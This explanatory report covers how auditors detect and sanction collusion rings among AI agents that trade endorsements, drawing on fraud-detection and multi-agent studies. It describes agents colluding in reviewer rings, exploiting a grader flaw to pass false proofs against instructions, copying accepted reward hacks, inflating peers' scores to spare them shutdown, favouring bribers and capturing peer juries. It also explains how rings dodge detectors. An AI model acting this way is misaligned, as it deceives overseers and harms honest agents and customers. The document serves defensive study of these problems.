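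To check that the chosen reviewers reject bad work, the owner can plant known faults in some submissions and count how many each reviewer catches. A reviewer that misses half of all faults has only a 3% chance of catching five in a row (0.5⁵). Showing with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than one in ten takes 29 catches in a row, because a reviewer that misses one in ten has just under a 5% chance of managing that (0.9²⁹). If one submission in twenty contains a planted fault, the test takes 580 submissions. The faults should resemble those that real writers make, for instance bugs that earlier reviews missed, since a reviewer that recognises a test may be strict only during tests. The owner also has to keep a list of the planted faults where the agents can't reach it, and remove every fault before the work goes out.

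## Finding rings in the record of endorsements

The owner of a pipeline can plant faults to find out which reviewers are lenient, but an auditor of an open marketplace usually can't and has to work from the record of who endorsed whom, when, with what score and in what words. A ring leaves traces in that record, but honest agents can also leave each of these traces.

| Trace | Why a ring leaves it | Innocent explanation |
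|---|---|---|
| Dense mutual endorsements | Members profit only if they endorse each other | Specialists often hire each other because few others do the work |
| Bursts of endorsements | One script runs all the accounts | An agent has just launched, or a customer files a month's ratings at once |
| Near-identical scores | Members give top marks whatever the quality | The work is good, or an automated check always returns the same value |
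| Copied text | One prompt writes all the reviews | Honest agents share a model and a review template |
| Few links outward | Fake customers have no other business | The agents serve one language, one trade or one company |

Several of these signs tend to occur together. *Quick survey of graph-based fraud detection methods* (2019) explains that dense groups of links often come from repeated bursts of activity, or from accounts that act almost in unison, which researchers call lockstep. Another sign is that reviewers' wallets share a source of funding. However, reviewers who have grown lenient without agreeing to do so can also show dense links and uniformly high scores.

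### Groups that keep turning up together

In 2012, Arjun Mukherjee, Bing Liu and Natalie Glance published a method for finding groups of fake reviewers on shopping sites. A single fake review is hard to recognise, but people paid to write fake reviews often work in teams that move from one product to the next.

The method starts by listing the reviewers of each product. It then finds every set of two or more reviewers who have all reviewed the same three or more products. Supermarkets use the same technique, called frequent itemset mining, to find goods that customers buy together.

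Two customers having rated the same three agents is, by itself, weak evidence of collusion. If 5,000 customers each rated 10 of 1,000 agents at random, about 1,000 pairs of customers would share three or more agents by chance, but only one or two groups of three customers would. Real customers tend to rate the same popular agents, so chance overlaps are much more common in practice.

The next step is to score each group's behavior. A group looks more suspicious if its members post close together in time, write similar text, give ratings far from everyone else's, review a product soon after its launch, or make up most of the product's reviewers. The score also rises with the size of the group and the number of products its members have reviewed in common.

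Finally, the method treats groups, their members and the products they review as more suspicious when they are linked to others that are suspicious. A group ranks higher if its members also belong to other suspicious groups, or if such groups review the same products. The program repeats this calculation until the ranking stops changing, much as EigenTrust does with trust.

Twenty fake customers who all rate the same five translation agents within an hour would be easy to detect. An operator who uses each fake customer for only one or two ratings would avoid detection at the first step, but would need many more fake customers.

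### Searching for dense blocks

A fake customer can also hide among honest ones by endorsing popular agents as well as its ring's own agents, which researchers call camouflage. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for dense groups that works just as well when fake customers use camouflage.

The search uses a graph with endorsers on one side and the agents they endorse on the other. It gives any set of endorsers and agents the score

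score = total weight of the endorsements inside the set / number of endorsers and agents in the set.

An endorsement of an agent that has d endorsements gets the weight 1/ln(d + 5), so endorsements of popular agents count for less. The program starts with all agents in the set. It removes the agent that contributes the least weight, recalculates the set's score, and repeats until no agents are left. It then reports the set that had the highest score.

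Suppose 40 honest customers each endorse two popular agents, P and Q. Three fake customers each endorse the same three ring agents. For camouflage, two of the fake customers also endorse P, and the third also endorses Q.

If every endorsement had the same weight, the honest customers would look more suspicious than the ring. The customers and the two popular agents, P and Q, have 80 endorsements among 42 parties, or 1.9 per party, while the ring has 9 among 6, or 1.5 per party. With FRAUDAR's weights, an endorsement of P or Q counts for 0.26 and one of a ring agent for 0.48. The ring then scores higher, at 0.72 per party compared with 0.50 for the honest group.

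| Who is left in the set | Total weight | Size of set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 25.95 | 48 | 0.54 |
| All but the 40 honest customers | 5.11 | 8 | 0.64 |
| The ring and P | 4.85 | 7 | 0.69 |
| The ring alone | 4.33 | 6 | 0.72 |
| The ring without one fake customer | 2.89 | 5 | 0.58 |

The program reports the ring. The camouflage does not change the ring's score, because endorsing P changes only the weight of endorsements of P. Hooi and colleagues prove that this holds for any amount of camouflage.

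Camouflage can still harm bystanders. If all three fakes had endorsed both P and Q, the highest-scoring set would have been the ring plus P and Q, at 0.73. The program would then have flagged two popular agents that had done nothing wrong.

The program always reports a set that scores at least half as high as the densest set in the graph, which limits how much fraud can go unnoticed. In data from TripAdvisor, the researchers calculated that 50 fake accounts promoting between 100 and 1,000 businesses would have to post fewer than 2% of the possible reviews to stay hidden. This assumes that at least half of each business's reviews are fake. The limit is looser where honest users also form dense groups, because a less dense ring won't stand out.

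The researchers also ran the program on a 2009 record of 41.7 million Twitter users. It found 4,031 accounts following 4,313 others, with 68% of all possible links between them. People judged a sample of these accounts, mixed with others, without knowing which ones the program had flagged. Of the sampled accounts, 57% of the followers and 40% of those they followed looked fraudulent or had disappeared from the site, compared with 25% of similarly popular accounts outside the group. This is strong evidence against the group as a whole, but for the other 43% of the followers, the only evidence is their links.

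### Rings in peer review

Academic peer review is the closest tested case, because at large computer science conferences the authors also review each other's papers. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to review, and software assigns papers using the bids and a measure of each reviewer's expertise. Members of a ring bid on each other's papers and give high scores to the ones they are assigned.

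Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether software can find collusion rings from bids and authorship alone. They used bids from a real AI conference with 596 reviewers and a partly synthetic dataset with 2,483. They assumed all these reviewers were honest, planted rings of various sizes, and ran several detection programs, including FRAUDAR.

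When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best program's list overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. Overlap is the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A program that listed all ten colluders and 22 innocent reviewers would score 31%.

Honest specialists cause much of the difficulty, since they also bid on each other's papers and form groups as dense as many rings. The programs also aren't given the size of the ring they are looking for. In the real conference's data, no honest group of 8 to 12 reviewers had all bid on each other's papers, yet the programs missed rings of that size whose members had. FRAUDAR worked very well on rings of 20 or more reviewers who made at least 80% of the possible bids on each other's papers, but it failed on rings of 14, even when they made every possible bid.

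In the real conference's data, undetected rings still got one of their own members assigned to up to 30% of their papers.

An auditor of an agent market would have some advantages over these programs, which couldn't use review scores, the text of reviews or reviewers' past collaborations. But agents can camouflage themselves more easily than conference reviewers can. A reviewer who bids on a stranger's paper may have to review it instead of an ally's, while an agent can endorse any number of popular strangers for a fraction of a cent each.

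### Rings of reviewer agents

Conference organisers are already dealing with such rings. In July 2026 AAAI, a large AI conference, reported evidence that reviewers had coordinated their bids outside its system. It responded by barring pairs of authors from reviewing each other's papers and by auditing suspicious cases.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of collusion with language-model agents in *CABAL*. Their conference had 100 invented papers and 140 reviewers, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. They ran it once with only honest reviewers, then with 18 or 47 colluders in rings of two or three, keeping everything else the same, and repeated the comparison seven times. They formed rings only from agents whose expertise matched each other's papers, so that the colluders' bids would look natural.

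When the reviewers were honest, fewer than 30% of the papers that the rings wanted to promote went to a reviewer from the author's ring, compared with about three-quarters when the reviewers colluded. Ring members then scored these papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than the honest reviewers of the same papers did.

The researchers tested detectors on one of these conferences. FRAUDAR caught 15 of the 18 colluders, but only by flagging 97 of the 140 reviewers. Picking 97 reviewers at random would have caught 12 or 13. FRAUDAR was mostly finding reviewers with shared expertise. In the honest version of the conference, it flagged 13 of the same 18 agents, though none of them had colluded.

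Counting only the strongest bids made the search more precise. A program called TellTail, which looks for unexpectedly many mutual links, then flagged about four reviewers on average, of whom about three were colluders. But it missed the other 15 colluders. An auditor would also have to know beforehand that colluders used the strongest bids.

The two-point gap in scores may be a better clue than the bids, which were the only data available to these detectors. An auditor could check whether an endorser rates its partners higher than independent customers do. But this works only for agents with several customers.

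### How strangers keep a bargain

These experiments started with rings already formed. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* reports that people openly recruit partners on social media, and examines how strangers form rings. In the paper's model, a one-off deal between two reviewers fails. When a reviewer has to write the promised praise, the review it wants in return depends only on its partner, so praising the partner's paper takes effort and risks a penalty for no gain. Both reviewers can foresee this, so neither has a reason to start.

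The deals survive because authors see the reviews of their own papers, conferences come round every few months, and the recruitment group remembers who broke a promise. If g is what a member expects to gain from the deal in each round and w is what it expects to pay, keeping the bargain is worthwhile when

δ ≥ w/g,

where δ is the chance that the relationship lasts another round, reduced somewhat if the member values future gains less than present ones. If returning the favour costs $2 and the deal brings in $5, the chance has to be at least 40%. If a language model writes the review and the cost falls to 50 cents, 10% is enough.

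A public registry of endorsements makes deals to trade high ratings easier to enforce, because every member can see whether the promised five stars arrived. Assigning reviewers at random makes these deals harder to enforce, because members can't tell whether a partner who never got the agreed paper was unlucky or never bid on it.

In the paper's simulation, random assignment cut the success rate of the best-disguised bids from 67% to 31%. At 67%, a partner who keeps bidding fails to get the paper they bid on twice in a row only 11% of the time, so two misses are suspicious. At 31%, six misses in a row are about as unlikely. By then, a partner who never bid has received six rounds of favours without returning any, and in the model, no rule can both deter this and spare most honest partners. In agent markets, random assignment is possible only where the platform, rather than the customer, chooses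 who evaluates the work.

The simulation also tested four kinds of detector, each set to flag 5% of honest reviewers. None scored above 0.322 on F1, a measure that combines the share of colluders caught with the share of flagged reviewers who are colluders, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. But some disguises undermined others, as when colluders bid on more papers to look ordinary and so formed more chance pairs with honest authors. This raised the score of the detector that looks for mutual bids from 0.156 to 0.322. Combining detectors may therefore work better than using any one alone, though the paper didn't test this.

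An auditor who watches only overall quality would probably miss these rings. With 5% of reviewers colluding, 70 honest papers lost their places, but the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, because most of the papers that replaced them were nearly as good.

### Comparing what agents say with what they do

A pipeline's owner can often read the agents' messages and have a model search them for deals. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough by comparing agents' messages with their actions.

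The researchers used three simulated workplaces. In the first, hospital departments schedule patients and share supplies. In the second, agents for software engineers divide up a list of tasks, and in the third, assistants arrange meetings. The agents are supposed to maximise a shared total, and the researchers can calculate each agent's contribution to it.

This lets them measure an agent's *regret*, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. A group's *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. If members of a suspected ring could each have earned 1 more point and the other agents 4 more points each, the ring's advantage is 3. Separately, GPT-5.4 reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

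The researchers tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. The judge rated the agents' conversations as more suspicious when they had the channel, by 0.51 on average. But the channel did not reliably give the agents an advantage. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as would be expected by chance, and the average rise was too small to distinguish from zero.

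Some of that suspicious talk may have been innocent. In one private message quoted in the paper, an agent says which task it plans to take and suggests avoiding duplicates, which is ordinary teamwork. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, did gain a significant advantage from the private channel over 50 runs. But the researchers chose it for the longer test because its advantage already looked large, so the result is weak evidence about models in general.

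When the pair was told to maximise its own joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, and the judge's rating of the messages rose by at least one point for 15 of the 19. But the models whose messages looked worst weren't the ones that gained most. The correlation between rating and advantage was slightly negative and not clearly different from zero. An auditor who only reads the conversation can therefore miss agents that gain an unfair advantage without discussing it, and accuse agents that discuss collusion but gain nothing from it.

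The researchers use the term "collusion on paper" for agents that only talk about colluding. For example, agents running on Kimi K2 were told to collude over the software tasks but gained no significant advantage. To check whether other agents were taking the best tasks before them, the researchers let the colluders choose first. Choosing first made little difference, which suggests that the colluders had better choices available and didn't take them.

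Coalition advantage is better suited to testing a suspected ring than to searching a whole market, because the auditor must already know which agents to suspect and what each could have earned by acting differently.

An auditor could run a simpler check by comparing the agents an endorser praises with the ones it hires. If six agents give a translator five stars but all hire other translators for their own work, their praise deserves less weight. One agent doing this means little, since it may have found a cheaper supplier.

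### When most of the flagged agents are innocent

Even a good detector flags mostly innocent agents when rings are rare. Suppose 100 of a market's 10,000 agents belong to rings. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 90 ring members and 198 innocent agents, so only 31% of the flagged agents belong to rings. If just 20 agents belonged to rings, that share would be 8%.

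A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the auditor runs another detector on the 288 flagged agents, with the same error rates as the first but independent errors. It flags 81 of the 90 guilty agents and about 4 of the 198 innocent ones, so 95% of the agents flagged by both detectors are guilty.

But traces often share an innocent cause. Specialists may have dense mutual links, few outward links and similar wording because they do the same work. If half of the innocent agents that failed one check also fail the other, 99 of them remain alongside the 81 guilty, so only 45% of the agents that fail both checks are guilty. An auditor should therefore choose a second check of a different kind, such as redoing a sample of the work, rather than another measure of the same links.

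A flag should start an inquiry, or reduce the weight of the endorsements concerned, before it leads to any penalty. Jecmen and colleagues urge conference organisers to investigate thoroughly by hand before acting against anyone, because a false accusation can ruin a career. In a market, the platform could count a flagged group's endorsements of each other as a single endorsement while it investigates. This removes most of what a ring gains and lets honest specialists keep working. It still harms those specialists somewhat, especially if they have few customers outside the group, so the platform should set a deadline for the inquiry.

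The auditor also needs to know the detector's real error rates, and can estimate them by copying the blind test that Hooi and colleagues ran on Twitter accounts.

### Preferring signals that are expensive to avoid

Rings change their behaviour once they know what auditors look for. They can have a language model reword each review for a fraction of a cent, and use a script to spread the ratings over a month and mix some fours in with the fives. Detectors that rely on copied text, timing or identical scores may catch only careless rings, while honest agents, who have no reason to disguise anything, keep triggering them. If the detector in the example caught only 10% of ring members after they adapted, it would flag 10 guilty agents along with the same 198 innocent ones, and about 5% of its flags would be correct.

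Dense links are harder to disguise because a ring has to endorse its members somehow. But it can spread those endorsements more thinly. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) describes a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo that used 3 million fake accounts to follow 20 customers. The density of links within the group was close to that among ordinary users. The paper finds FRAUDAR vulnerable to this tactic.

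A ring needs more identities to spread its endorsements thinly. Suppose it wants to give ten agents 30 endorsements each. If 30 fake customers each endorse all ten, there are 300 endorsements among 40 parties, or 7.5 each. If each fake customer endorses only one agent, the ring needs 300 fake customers, but there are now 300 endorsements among 310 parties, or just under one each, which looks quite ordinary. The extra customers cost almost nothing where identities are free, but a $10 deposit for each identity raises the money tied up from $300 to $3,000. Searching for dense groups therefore works much better in a market where identities are already expensive.

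A lack of outside customers is also expensive to hide, because a ring can get repeat orders from established customers only by satisfying them.

A random recheck of finished jobs is also hard for a ring to evade. The platform can announce the recheck as long as it keeps the choice of jobs secret. To pass, the ring's members would have to stop praising bad work, because rewording reviews or adding more fake customers wouldn't help.

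## Judging and sanctioning a suspected ring

Suppose an auditor has flagged six translation agents that praise each other and has rechecked some of their work. The platform can discount their endorsements of each other, reverse acceptances they gave, suspend them, expel them, or seize money they staked. If the six turn out to be honest specialists, some of these sanctions are much easier to undo than others.

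| Response | Effect on a real ring | Cost to honest agents if the platform is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discount endorsements | Removes most of the gain from mutual praise | Lower scores until the platform restores the weights |
| Reverse acceptances | Stops others from building on bad work | Rework for them and for everyone who used the work |
| Suspend | Stops new fraud during the inquiry | Lost income, and customers who may not come back |
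| Expel | Ends what the identity can earn | Loss of a record that may have taken years to build |
| Seize a stake | Makes fraud expensive and can repay victims | Lost money, which the platform can return only if it still holds it |

How sure the platform needs to be depends on these costs. If acting against an innocent agent costs I, and acting against a guilty one prevents harm of H, acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt exceeds

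I / (I + H).

If discounting costs an honest agent $10 in lost work and prevents $40 of harm by a ring member, the platform should discount when the probability that an agent belongs to a ring is above 20%. If expulsion costs an honest agent $900 and prevents a further $100 of harm, the threshold is 90%. In the previous section's example, 31% of the agents flagged by one detector belonged to rings, compared with 95% of those flagged by two independent detectors. One flag would therefore justify a discount, but expulsion would require both.

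Automatic suspension can often hit honest agents, though it seems a mild penalty. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of agents, freezes an agent whose reasoning strays more than two standard deviations from its mandate. If honest agents' scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of checks will exceed that limit by chance, so an honest agent has a 68% chance of being frozen at least once in 50 independent checks. At three standard deviations, the chance would be about 6.5%. The design leaves the threshold to human adjudicators.

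Seizing a stake needs more caution, especially where a contract destroys the money immediately. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) suggests a human should sign off before software seizes a large stake. Holding the money until the appeal period ends would also help.

In the open environments that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes, nobody has the power to expel an agent. A scoring service can only stop counting the agent's endorsements, and buyers can stop hiring it.

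### A quarter of the agents objected

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri and colleagues, Google DeepMind, September 2026) describes agents that noticed fraud but had no power to stop it. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. Whenever the automatic grader passed a proof, the platform copied it into a library that every agent could read. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the grader would detect it.

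According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems in just under an hour when one of them found a flaw that let false proofs pass. Other agents saw its proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, they had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Of the agents, 9% cheated without hesitation, another 5% cheated after first refusing, and 62% never noticed the fraud. Each problem closed as soon as someone's proof passed, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. One agent that changed its mind had watched others cheat without consequences and concluded that the warning was a bluff.

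The other 24% objected, although nobody had asked them to police the library. They messaged colleagues, posted public warnings, filed bug reports and went on strike. Their formal complaints went to an address nobody monitored. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' explanation that the protest failed because agents could not dispute a result, remove a false proof or punish whoever had submitted it.

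Fixing the grader would have stopped this trick, but the researchers saw the same behaviour in other runs and expect agents to keep finding new flaws faster than people can repair them. They recommend graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences, an idea from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources.

Speed matters here as much as power, because a person who answered every complaint within half an hour would still have been too late for the last problem.

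### Warning before acceptance

When the grader accepted a false proof, its verdict also acted as an endorsement of the method. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured the effect of such verdicts in 17 experiments. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly.

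Of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

An honest agent's warning, which named the faulty test and repeated the rule, was much more effective if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% when the record marked the same cheat as accepted. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying, so they seem to have taken it as permission.

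More warnings also reduced cheating. In another experiment without labels, one visible cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings.

Adding to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat undid only part of the damage, reducing copying from 96% to 68%. The reversal and the penalty were reported together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

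Rejecting a cheat from the start didn't fully protect the team either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the work in the record still cheated. The record still showed them code that passed the faulty test. So a platform that reverses an acceptance should probably also remove the work from the shared library, and keep a copy for the auditor and any appeal. Vaid recommends testing this but hasn't done so.

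The habit also carried over to new work. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Restarting an agent may therefore do some of what a suspension is meant to do. Similarly, in Cahyono's experiments, wiping memory ended collusion once the reward had stopped.

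The faulty tests made cheating the only way to get work accepted, so agents might copy less if they could get work accepted honestly. Cheating also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A marketplace could similarly wait a few hours before counting new endorsements in its scores, so that others can object before the praise attracts customers.

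### When agents can expel each other

Google DeepMind's second paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (4 December 2026), tested what happens when agents can act on their objections. The study again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, in more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026). Most of the agents ran on Gemini 4 models.

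Between 44% and 50% of all proofs were fraudulent without governance mechanisms. With the mechanisms in place, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to watch each other.

The result is impressive, but formal mathematics gives a jury unusually good evidence. A juror who doubts a proof can open the file and find the trick. A five-star rating for a mediocre translation could be an honest opinion, and a deal to trade praise may leave nothing to examine. Juries in an endorsement market would probably punish more innocent agents and clear more guilty ones.

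The mechanisms broke down when a dishonest coalition controlled about half the agents, because it could take over the peer juries and use them to remove honest members. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted better.

### How large a bloc has to be

A simple model shows how quickly the danger grows. Suppose the platform draws nine jurors at random from a large pool, a bloc makes up a share p of the pool, and its members always vote together. All honest jurors vote correctly. The number of bloc members on the jury then follows a binomial distribution, and the bloc wins a majority with probability

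P = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to k = 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of nine.

| Bloc's share of the pool | Wins a majority of nine | Wins at least one of 20 cases | Wins seven of nine votes | Can block a seven-vote conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.8% | under 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 33% | under 0.1% | 26% |
| 30% | 9.9% | 87.5% | 0.4% | 54% |
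| 40% | 27% | 99.8% | 2.5% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | 9.0% | 91% |

A bloc with 30% of the pool loses nine cases out of ten. But if it can open 20 cases against honest agents, it has an 87.5% chance of winning at least one, so random selection offers little protection if accusations require no deposit. If every failed accusation costs a $10 deposit, the bloc loses about $91 in deposits for each case it wins. But the deposit would also deter honest agents from reporting fraud if they earn half a cent a job.

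Requiring seven votes out of nine makes it much harder to convict an innocent agent. But it also lets three votes block the conviction of a guilty one, and a bloc that makes up 30% of the jury pool will get at least three seats more than half the time. A simple majority is better for a temporary discount, where letting a ring continue is a greater danger than penalizing an innocent agent. Expulsion should require seven votes.

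Larger juries help while the bloc is a minority. With 25 jurors, a 30% bloc wins a majority less than 2% of the time. A 50% bloc wins half of all cases whatever the size of the jury, and each honest member it expels makes the next case easier to win. If a bloc of 50 in a pool of 100 expels ten honest members, it holds 56% of the pool and wins more than 60% of cases with nine jurors.

The platform should give each operator only one place in the jury pool, or a bloc can grow by registering more identities.

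Jurors with different operators may still run on the same model. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model a shared wiki with no search or list of pages, so one copy could read another's message only by guessing the page's exact title. The average rate of collusion across five models rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128. Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the single-model results would predict, because the two models tended to choose different titles. A platform should therefore limit how many jurors share a model, even if they can't talk to each other.

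### What an appeal can repair

An appeal to nine new jurors reduces the danger from a bloc if only a convicted agent can appeal. A bloc with 30% of the pool would then have to win twice in a row to expel an innocent agent, which happens 1% of the time (0.099²). Over 20 cases, its chance of at least one lasting conviction falls from 87.5% to 18%.

Ring members can appeal too. If the bloc votes to acquit its own members, a guilty one escapes 9.9% of the time with one jury and 19% with two. That increase is usually acceptable where expulsion is hard to undo. Letting accusers appeal acquittals would remove the protection that appeals give innocent agents. If the losing side always appeals and the second jury's decision is final, the bloc again has a 9.9% chance of convicting an innocent agent.

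New jurors also need better evidence than the first jury's opinion. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where agents could steal from and attack each other, and report crimes. When a signed record of every action was available, it proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone. An endorsement system could keep the same kind of record of jobs, payments, ratings and the evidence behind each verdict, though a record of actions can't show whether a translation was any good.

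An accused agent loses income while it waits for a decision. If suspensions lapsed after a set deadline, a slow inquiry would not turn into an expulsion. If the appeal succeeds, the platform should restore the agent's score and endorsements, return any stake, and notify services that copied the verdict. Guilty agents may also need a way back, because without one their operators have more reason to return under a new name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents reduce an offender's standing in proportion to a proven breach and restore it once the offender has made amends.

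### Peer juries or an outside authority

Peers know the work and can act quickly. DeepMind's objectors understood the false proofs during the fraud, but the people who could have stopped it didn't look until afterwards. Peers can also share the judging, which matters if a market produces thousands of disputes worth a few cents each.

Agents that judge their peers have to keep dealing with them afterward. They may compete with the accused, depend on it for referrals, or expect it to judge them later. They may also be too lenient, since models sometimes inflate a peer's scores to save it from being shut down.

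Agents can vote differently on the same penalty depending on how it is presented. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, studied agents that shared a simulated fishery and wrote their own laws. The same law to exile members passed 8% of the time when a preview immediately named who would have to go, and 55% of the time when the removal waited for a future crisis. The exiles had done nothing wrong and were removed only because the fishery couldn't feed everyone. Still, the result is a reason to set penalties before anyone is accused, and to let jurors decide only whether the agent did what its accuser alleges.

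An outside authority has no colleagues to protect, and somebody can hold it responsible for its decisions. A company that runs the market, for example, can publish its rules, give reasons for its decisions, and answer to customers or a court. But an outside authority works only while it is honest. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiments, agents from three organisations shared a town, and one of the organisations ran the server that judged every crime. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and convicted innocent agents on all 55 of its false reports.

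The agents kept filing reports that led to no action, and never proposed removing an agent that belonged to the cheating organisation. When each organisation could check a shared record for itself, the same tricks produced no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind that record, and all the agents ran on Grok, but the team registered the experiments in advance and published every run. A marketplace owner whose own agents compete in it has much the same conflict of interest as the dishonest host.

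Money can also compromise a judge. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran a game in which five agents could contribute to a common pool. One of them, the leader, could fine the others. The others could pay the leader privately, but the leader could accept a payment and still fine the sender.

Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave smaller fines to members who offered them payments. Leaders whose only goal was their own earnings fined members who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if they offered no payment and 1.8 points if they did. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first also fined less after an offer, 0.7 points compared with 2.3. Members chose whether to offer a payment, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders were not lenient towards members who paid, but they often fined so heavily that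 the fines reduced what the group gained by cooperating.

Publishing contributions, offers and fines didn't solve the problem. In GPT-5.6 Luna groups, one member who contributed nothing and offered the leader one point a round cut the group's earnings by 15% to 19% when the history was hidden, and by 20% to 26% when everyone could see it. When the history was visible, other members' offers to the leader also doubled or quadrupled under two of the three sets of instructions, though from a very low level. As with Vaid's rejected cheats, others may have learned from the visible history what they could get away with. Platforms should still give auditors the full case file, but a public notice needs only the verdict and the rule the agent broke.

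Punishment may not teach an agent anything either. In a study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of simulated time. The main offender's prompt had encouraged it to cause trouble, so its persistence is weak evidence about ordinary agents. But it shows why a sanction should either limit what the agent can do or penalize the operator enough that they change the prompt. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them, which is a reason to hide reporters' names from the accused.

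A sensible division lets peers impose quick, reversible measures, such as a warning, a discount or a short suspension, and leaves expelling agents and seizing stakes to an outside body. Neither should control the only copy of the evidence.

### When a false endorsement breaks the law

An operator may face legal penalties as well as the platform's own sanctions. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, prohibits a business from creating or selling a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product, or had the experience described. It also prohibits offering money or other incentives for reviews that express a particular opinion. Each knowing violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000.

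The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, prohibits businesses from submitting fake consumer reviews or commissioning others to write them. A review is fake if it is presented as reflecting a person's genuine experience but doesn't. The Act also prohibits hiding that a reviewer received an incentive. Businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

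An operator who invents twenty customers to praise its translation agent on a shopping site would plainly risk liability under both laws. Using a language model to write the reviews is no defence. Two companies that promise each other five stars regardless of quality may also be offering incentives for praise, even though the companies and purchases are real.

The laws apply less clearly to reviews between agents. Both were written to protect consumers, and UK law defines a consumer as an individual acting mainly outside their business. So when one company's purchasing agent rates another company's data service, the rating may fall outside the UK ban if only businesses use it. The ban could apply if a person's shopping agent relies on the same score to choose a seller.

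The US rule covers reviews on websites or platforms that receive and display consumer evaluations. A website that shows ERC-8004 ratings to shoppers might qualify, but it is less clear that a contract read only by software would. Nobody in particular runs that contract, so the UK duty to remove fake reviews would more naturally fall on the businesses that display its contents.

It is also unclear whose experience an agent's review describes. Suppose an agent buys a translation, checks it and honestly gives it four stars, but its operator never sees the work. The purchase was real, but no person experienced the service. Labelling the review as an agent's and linking it to the job would at least avoid implying that a human customer wrote it.

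The hardest case is an agent that starts trading praise without being told to. An agent can't be sued or fined, so a regulator would pursue its operator. In the US, the size of the penalty may depend on what the operator knew or should have known, and an operator who ignored a platform's warning about the agent's reviews would have trouble claiming not to have known.
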